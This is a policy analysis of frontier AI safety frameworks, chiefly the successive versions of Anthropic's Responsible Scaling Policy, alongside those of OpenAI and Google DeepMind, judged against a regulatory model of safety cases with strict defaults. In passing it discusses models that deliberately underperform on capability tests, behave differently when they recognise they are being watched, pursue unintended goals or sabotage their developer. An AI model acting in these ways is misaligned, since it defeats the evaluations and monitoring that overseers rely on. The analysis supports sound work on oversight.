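A threshold set below the point where danger begins causes false alarms. Suppose 40 new models a year take a test with a maximum score of 100. Ten score in the thirties, 12 in the forties, ten in the fifties, five in the sixties and three higher. Experts agree that danger begins between 60 and 70, but not on the exact score. Every model that reaches the threshold needs extra safeguards, which cost $10 million.

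| Line | Models that reach it | If danger begins at 60 | If danger begins at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3 | 5 dangerous models missed | No errors |
| 60 | 8 | No errors | 5 false alarms |
| 50 | 18 | 10 false alarms | 15 false alarms |

Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 60. A threshold of 60 looks best if scores are perfect, but if they can be wrong by up to five points, a dangerous model that deserves 62 could get 57 and fall below it. A threshold of 50 would still catch that model. Assessors would still disagree about models that score around 50, but none of those models is dangerous.

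Lowering the threshold from 60 to 50 adds ten false alarms a year, which together cost $100 million. If it also catches one dangerous model every two years that the higher threshold would miss, the cost is $200 million for each extra dangerous model caught. That is worth paying if a missed model has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a $20 billion disaster.

Anthropic already does something similar for CB-1. It applies the safeguards to new models at the public frontier by default, and says that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once the safeguards are in place. This works because the filters inconvenience some biologists but still let Anthropic sell the model. If crossing CB-2 meant keeping a model off the market, a false alarm could cost billions, and a developer would fight hard over the test results.

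A low line also becomes outdated quickly. If every model in the example gains ten points a year, 30 of the 40 will reach the line next year and all 40 the year after. If danger begins at 70, 22 of them will still be harmless. Developers will ask for a higher line, and the regulator will still have to say where danger begins.

The margin protects against ordinary measurement error, but not against a model that deliberately underperforms. Such a model could score 35 whether its true ability was 55 or 95. A regulator that relies on a low threshold therefore also needs evidence that the score reflects the model's full ability, such as results after further training on the test's tasks. Assessors can disagree about how much evidence is enough.

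## How well the two-route structure fits frontier safety policies

Under a frontier safety policy, the developer decides how much evidence is enough for its own model, using rules it wrote itself, whereas in a regulated industry an outside reviewer decides. These policies still contain parts of a two-route regime, which needs fixed criteria, a right to argue, an independent judge and a strict default. Anthropic's policy is the best one to examine for these parts because the company has published every version since 2023 and the versions differ a great deal.

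### Two ways to release a model

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy named its tests in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from the capability thresholds. Its reasons, given in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), were that tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

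Under version 2.2, Anthropic could release a model with basic safeguards if the model was far enough below the thresholds. If the model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic could still release it with the stronger ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, after checking that it was well short of the next threshold.

Anthropic's policy required a full assessment when a new model reached four times the effective compute of the last fully tested one, or after six months of improvements in techniques such as prompting and further training. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more operations. Anthropic then had to make a compelling case that it had identified the main ways someone could misuse the model. Its tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the skills needed for such misuse, even without its trained refusals and with the tools a realistic attacker would have.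 Anthropic also had to forecast whether the results would change before the next round of tests.

Anthropic promised that if it couldn't show all this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This is an argued route with a strict default, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as supporters of safety cases want.

Anthropic's policy also had a second, harsher default. If Anthropic couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, it could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those also fell short, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected this to be rare.

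However, the ASL-3 safeguards had few fixed requirements. Anthropic had to show that attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help from the model, but the policy set no pass mark and no minimum hours of testing. One of the few numbers was an expectation that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security or closely related work. If Anthropic's argument about the model had failed, it would therefore have had to make another argument about the safeguards.

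The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judged both arguments. They also interpreted ambiguous wording and proposed changes to the policy, which the board approved. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learned of each decision before a release, but the policy didn't require their consent.

### The strict default in use

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had been able to rule out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the basic safeguards.

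The stronger safeguards included filters that check conversations in real time for help with such weapons. Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under this limit, which would give the security team a chance to notice.

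This is how a strict default should work. Nobody had to prove that Opus 4 was dangerous, and doubt didn't delay its safeguards. But the episode was a fairly easy test of the default. Anthropic had spent months preparing the safeguards, and they affected a narrow range of questions, so the company could sell the model from the first day. The episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would have accepted a default that kept Opus 4 off the market.

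Two details show what the missing independent judge might have added. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders was no longer required. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's explanation was reasonable, since an amateur weapon-maker is more likely to trick a model than to steal it. But the fallback isn't fixed if the company can change it a week before needing it. The gap that The Next Web reported in the filters on contractors' platforms also opened that month.

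### The affirmative case

For AI research, version 2.2 instead required Anthropic to meet the ASL-3 security standard and write an *affirmative case* if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The case would identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. The evidence would cover what the model could do, whether its goals were sound, and how well monitoring and other safeguards would contain it.

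An affirmative case is a safety case that addresses misalignment. Here, a developer that reached the threshold had to make this case, and no list of safeguards could replace it. In a two-route regime, by contrast, the safety case is usually a way to avoid the fixed requirements.

At first Anthropic could easily show that a model hadn't reached this threshold, because it only had to show that the model couldn't handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Models could soon do those tasks, so Anthropic had to rely on judgement, including the survey of 16 staff that METR criticised. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

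The same kind of doubt had led Anthropic to treat Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. This time it did not go that far, but it published the sabotage report that METR reviewed, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report served much of the purpose of an affirmative case, but Anthropic did not acknowledge that its policy required one, and it dropped the requirement two weeks later.

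### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy mainly because of a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found lists of controls for future models too rigid, and preferred to describe the argument a developer should be able to make.

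For each threshold, the new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans and recommendations nearly match for known biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. They differ most on automated research, where Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor malicious insiders could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

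Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. For each kind of danger, it must assess how much risk remains after its safeguards, say whether it thinks it has crossed the threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It must also disclose where its safeguards differed from what the previous report described.

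The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) looks a lot like a safety case. Its section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, most of which concern how likely a model is to have harmful goals and whether safeguards would stop it from acting on them. One is that severe harmful goals present across nearly all of a model's behaviour are very unlikely to have escaped notice. Four sub-claims support it, drawing on earlier models, deliberately corrupted training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each sub-claim alone supports only the weaker conclusion that such goals are unlikely or somewhat unlikely.

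Whether the four sub-claims add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose a reader starts with even odds of a hidden problem, and each sub-claim divides those odds by three. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2 percent. If all four depend on the models not recognising that they are being watched, together they may be worth little more than a single sub-claim, which would leave a probability of about 25 percent. Anthropic lists such recognition among the report's limitations. It also had Claude review the assessment, which is a questionable choice because the assessment is about whether Claude can be trusted.

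Critics can challenge specific points in a numbered argument, and the disclosure rule has been useful, as the gap in the contractors' filters showed. But a weak risk report has different consequences from a weak safety case.

### If the argument is weak

Suppose a draft risk report gives a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and staff reviewers find the reasoning behind even that figure poor. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would have had to strengthen its safeguards or restrict the model if the risk was above the acceptable level. Under version 3.4, dated July 2026 and still listed as current on 2 December, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the criticism and decide whether to continue. They can continue if they publish an explanation of why the benefits justify the risk.

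Anthropic adds conditions if its explanation relies on the argument that its own models add little to risks that other developers would create anyway. It must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Their approval is a real check, but the argument is dangerous to allow. If five companies together create a 10 percent risk, and any one of them could withdraw without reducing that risk much, all five can truthfully report that they add very little.

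Version 3.4 requires a delay in only two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic must delay until it can too. If competitors are close and at least one is careless, which is the most likely situation, neither rule applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the policy doesn't require it to.

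### Was a promise broken?

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a commitment. Some say employees repeatedly told them that the policy would bind the company, and that people chose jobs because of it. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had an escape clause that covered only an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research group GovAI, write that Anthropic broadened the clause in version 2. The broader clause let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government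 to act.

The clause helps Anthropic's defence less than it might seem to. In version 3.0, the company acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, had not yet arisen. It replaced the rule instead of using the exception, and did so before following the rule became a burden. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, responds that he always expected large revisions to a policy this new, and that he had hoped commitments like these would lead to regulation, which now looks unlikely. This fairly describes his own expectations, but people outside the company could rely only on what it had published.

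Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more transparent. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to redact. But they never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one that nobody would follow. They consider keeping the promise to pause, which would have meant falling behind, and keeping it while relying on the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it added.

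They report another of Anthropic's reasons, which matters for any two-route regime. Because crossing a threshold could bring very costly safeguards or a pause, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. As the cost model predicts, a harsher default makes weak arguments more attractive, and here Anthropic was also judging its own argument. One remedy would have been an outside judge, but Anthropic chose the other and made the consequence milder.

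### A threshold met in November

The difference between the versions soon mattered in practice. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its automated-research threshold. It made no separate announcement, but Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended prospectus dated 10 November. Anthropic based the determination on the overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

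Both statements can be true, because a company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is for the rate of AI progress to double, which Anthropic can either observe or expect, provided progress seems likely to accelerate further. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means it grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

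The August report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". A rule about doubling could not settle such a close call, so what happens next matters more than the exact date of crossing.

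Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, a year in which effective compute grew, or looked set to grow, about a thousandfold. Crossing it called for security able to stop a state from stealing the weights, at a minimum, and Anthropic expected to require an affirmative case too. By the logic of that version, a company without such security would have had to stop training more capable models or invoke the escape clause. Version 3.4 asks for much less:

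- ambitious research projects on security
- complete records of important AI development work, which AI systems search for signs of trouble
- systematic tests of its models' goals and behaviour
- an internal team that finds more ways around the filters than outside bounty hunters do
- risk reports on all of this, which at least one outside expert reviews

These items are useful, and Anthropic has finished at least one. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system for attacking the company's own filters met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed this itself by comparing the system with its bounty programmes. But the company could complete every item on the list and still be unable to show that its models are safe, because the items are tasks rather than levels of safety.

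The filing also exposed a gap in the policy. The strictest rules on delay and outside review apply to a *model* that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic concluded that the *company* had met it, based on models that may not exist yet. According to Zinner, Anthropic was still evaluating the implications. A regulator with a strict default would have had to resolve this gap before anyone crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since announced its 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October plan for a broader policy on how fast AI development should go.

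### Safeguard reports and safety-case reviews

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also require an internal argument before they release a dangerous model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write a Capabilities Report, which an internal Safety Advisory Group uses to judge whether a model has reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. If it has, staff also write a Safeguards Report explaining how someone could use the model to cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work, and what risk remains. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

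OpenAI's framework has a stricter default than version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the High threshold until its safeguards are sufficient. At the next threshold, Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework also has an escape clause, as Anthropic's policy did before February 2026. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it confirms that the danger has changed, says publicly what it is doing, and stays more protective than the competitor.

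Google DeepMind uses the language of safety cases. Once a model reaches one of the company's thresholds for misuse, staff must show how they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. But it warns that it may not adopt all of its protocols if other developers don't adopt similar ones.

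A December 2025 study by Lily Stelling and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the written policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 52 percent.

These scores measure documents, so a company with a thin policy and careful engineers would score badly. The criteria also assume that methods from older industries suit AI, which Shlegeris, for one, doubts. The gaps that nearly all the companies shared are more informative than the total scores. Almost none stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or specified a level of capability at which it would pause development. Reviewers therefore can't tell whether a safety argument has succeeded,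 or what would follow if it failed. Anthropic rewrote its policy after the study came out, but filled neither gap.

### The fit, part by part

| Policy | Fixed criteria | Right to argue | Who judges | If the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Thresholds in words, safeguards defined by results | Yes | Chief executive and policy officer | Stronger safeguards, then restrictions |
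| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Thresholds in words, existing protections as a minimum | Yes, in risk reports | The same two people, with outside review in some cases | Disclosure, and delay in two situations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thresholds in words | Yes, in two reports | Chief executive, whom the board can overrule | No release at High, no further development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Thresholds in words | Yes, in a safety case | Corporate governance body | No general release |

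The right to argue fits these policies best. All three companies already write arguments that a regulator could review, and Anthropic publishes most of its own. If a law required safety cases, these developers would therefore have existing work to build on.

Fixed criteria fit frontier safety policies badly, partly because the policies are vaguely worded. Another reason is that crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, but the policies don't list specific measures that would be enough. Anthropic's protections against known biological weapons come closest to such a list, because the company has used them since May 2025 and other companies could copy them.

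None of the companies has an independent judge. The boards have some power, but directors also answer for the company's commercial success. Outside reviewers such as METR can find a weak argument but can't reject it.

The strict default is the part that has changed most. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still have one in their written policies, while Anthropic used its own in 2025 before dropping most of it. All three say in some form that their actions may depend on what competitors do. Amodei wrote in November that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". They may be willing, but at present they are not required to.

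### What a regulator would have to add

A regulator would first have to take control of how the thresholds are worded. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and changed the definition of its automated-research threshold in two of the updates. Under the second of these changes, the threshold doesn't count as crossed if progress holds steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The change may well be sensible, but a company shouldn't be able to redefine a legal threshold while it is close to crossing it. The regulator could let developers propose new wording and keep the old wording in force until it approved the change.

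California has taken a small step in this direction. Under Senate Bill 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty is less than two and a half hours of income for the model in the earlier example, which earns $10 million a day. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A law that enforces only what companies choose to promise gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic already deals with its legal duties in a separate document.

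The next addition is a list of safeguards that would be enough for compliance. For known biological weapons, a regulator could start with the ASL-3 protections and turn them into requirements an inspector can check, such as a minimum share of test attacks that the filters must catch, two-person approval for access to weights, and random tests of every way to reach the model. That would give developers a real fixed route, and a tolerable fallback if their safety case for different safeguards failed.

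No such list is available for automated research. Protection against theft by states is very hard to build, and it wouldn't stop a model from sabotaging its own developer. The default would have to be a limit on use. For example, a developer without an accepted safety case could keep running its existing models but couldn't use a more capable one for its research. Developers would have a lot to lose from such a limit, so they would fight a verdict against their safety case, and the regulator would need reviewers who could withstand that pressure.

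The regulator would also need to review the safety case before a large deployment, inside or outside the company. A risk report every three to six months describes decisions the company has already made, and the company deploys and retires some models between reports. Anthropic's reports could supply much of the text for the case.

Finally, the same default would have to apply to every frontier developer, including those that add only a little to the total risk. This would remove Anthropic's main reason for weakening its own policy, at least where domestic rivals are concerned. Anthropic also wants countries to align their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Otherwise, a developer could take a rejected safety case to a more lenient government.
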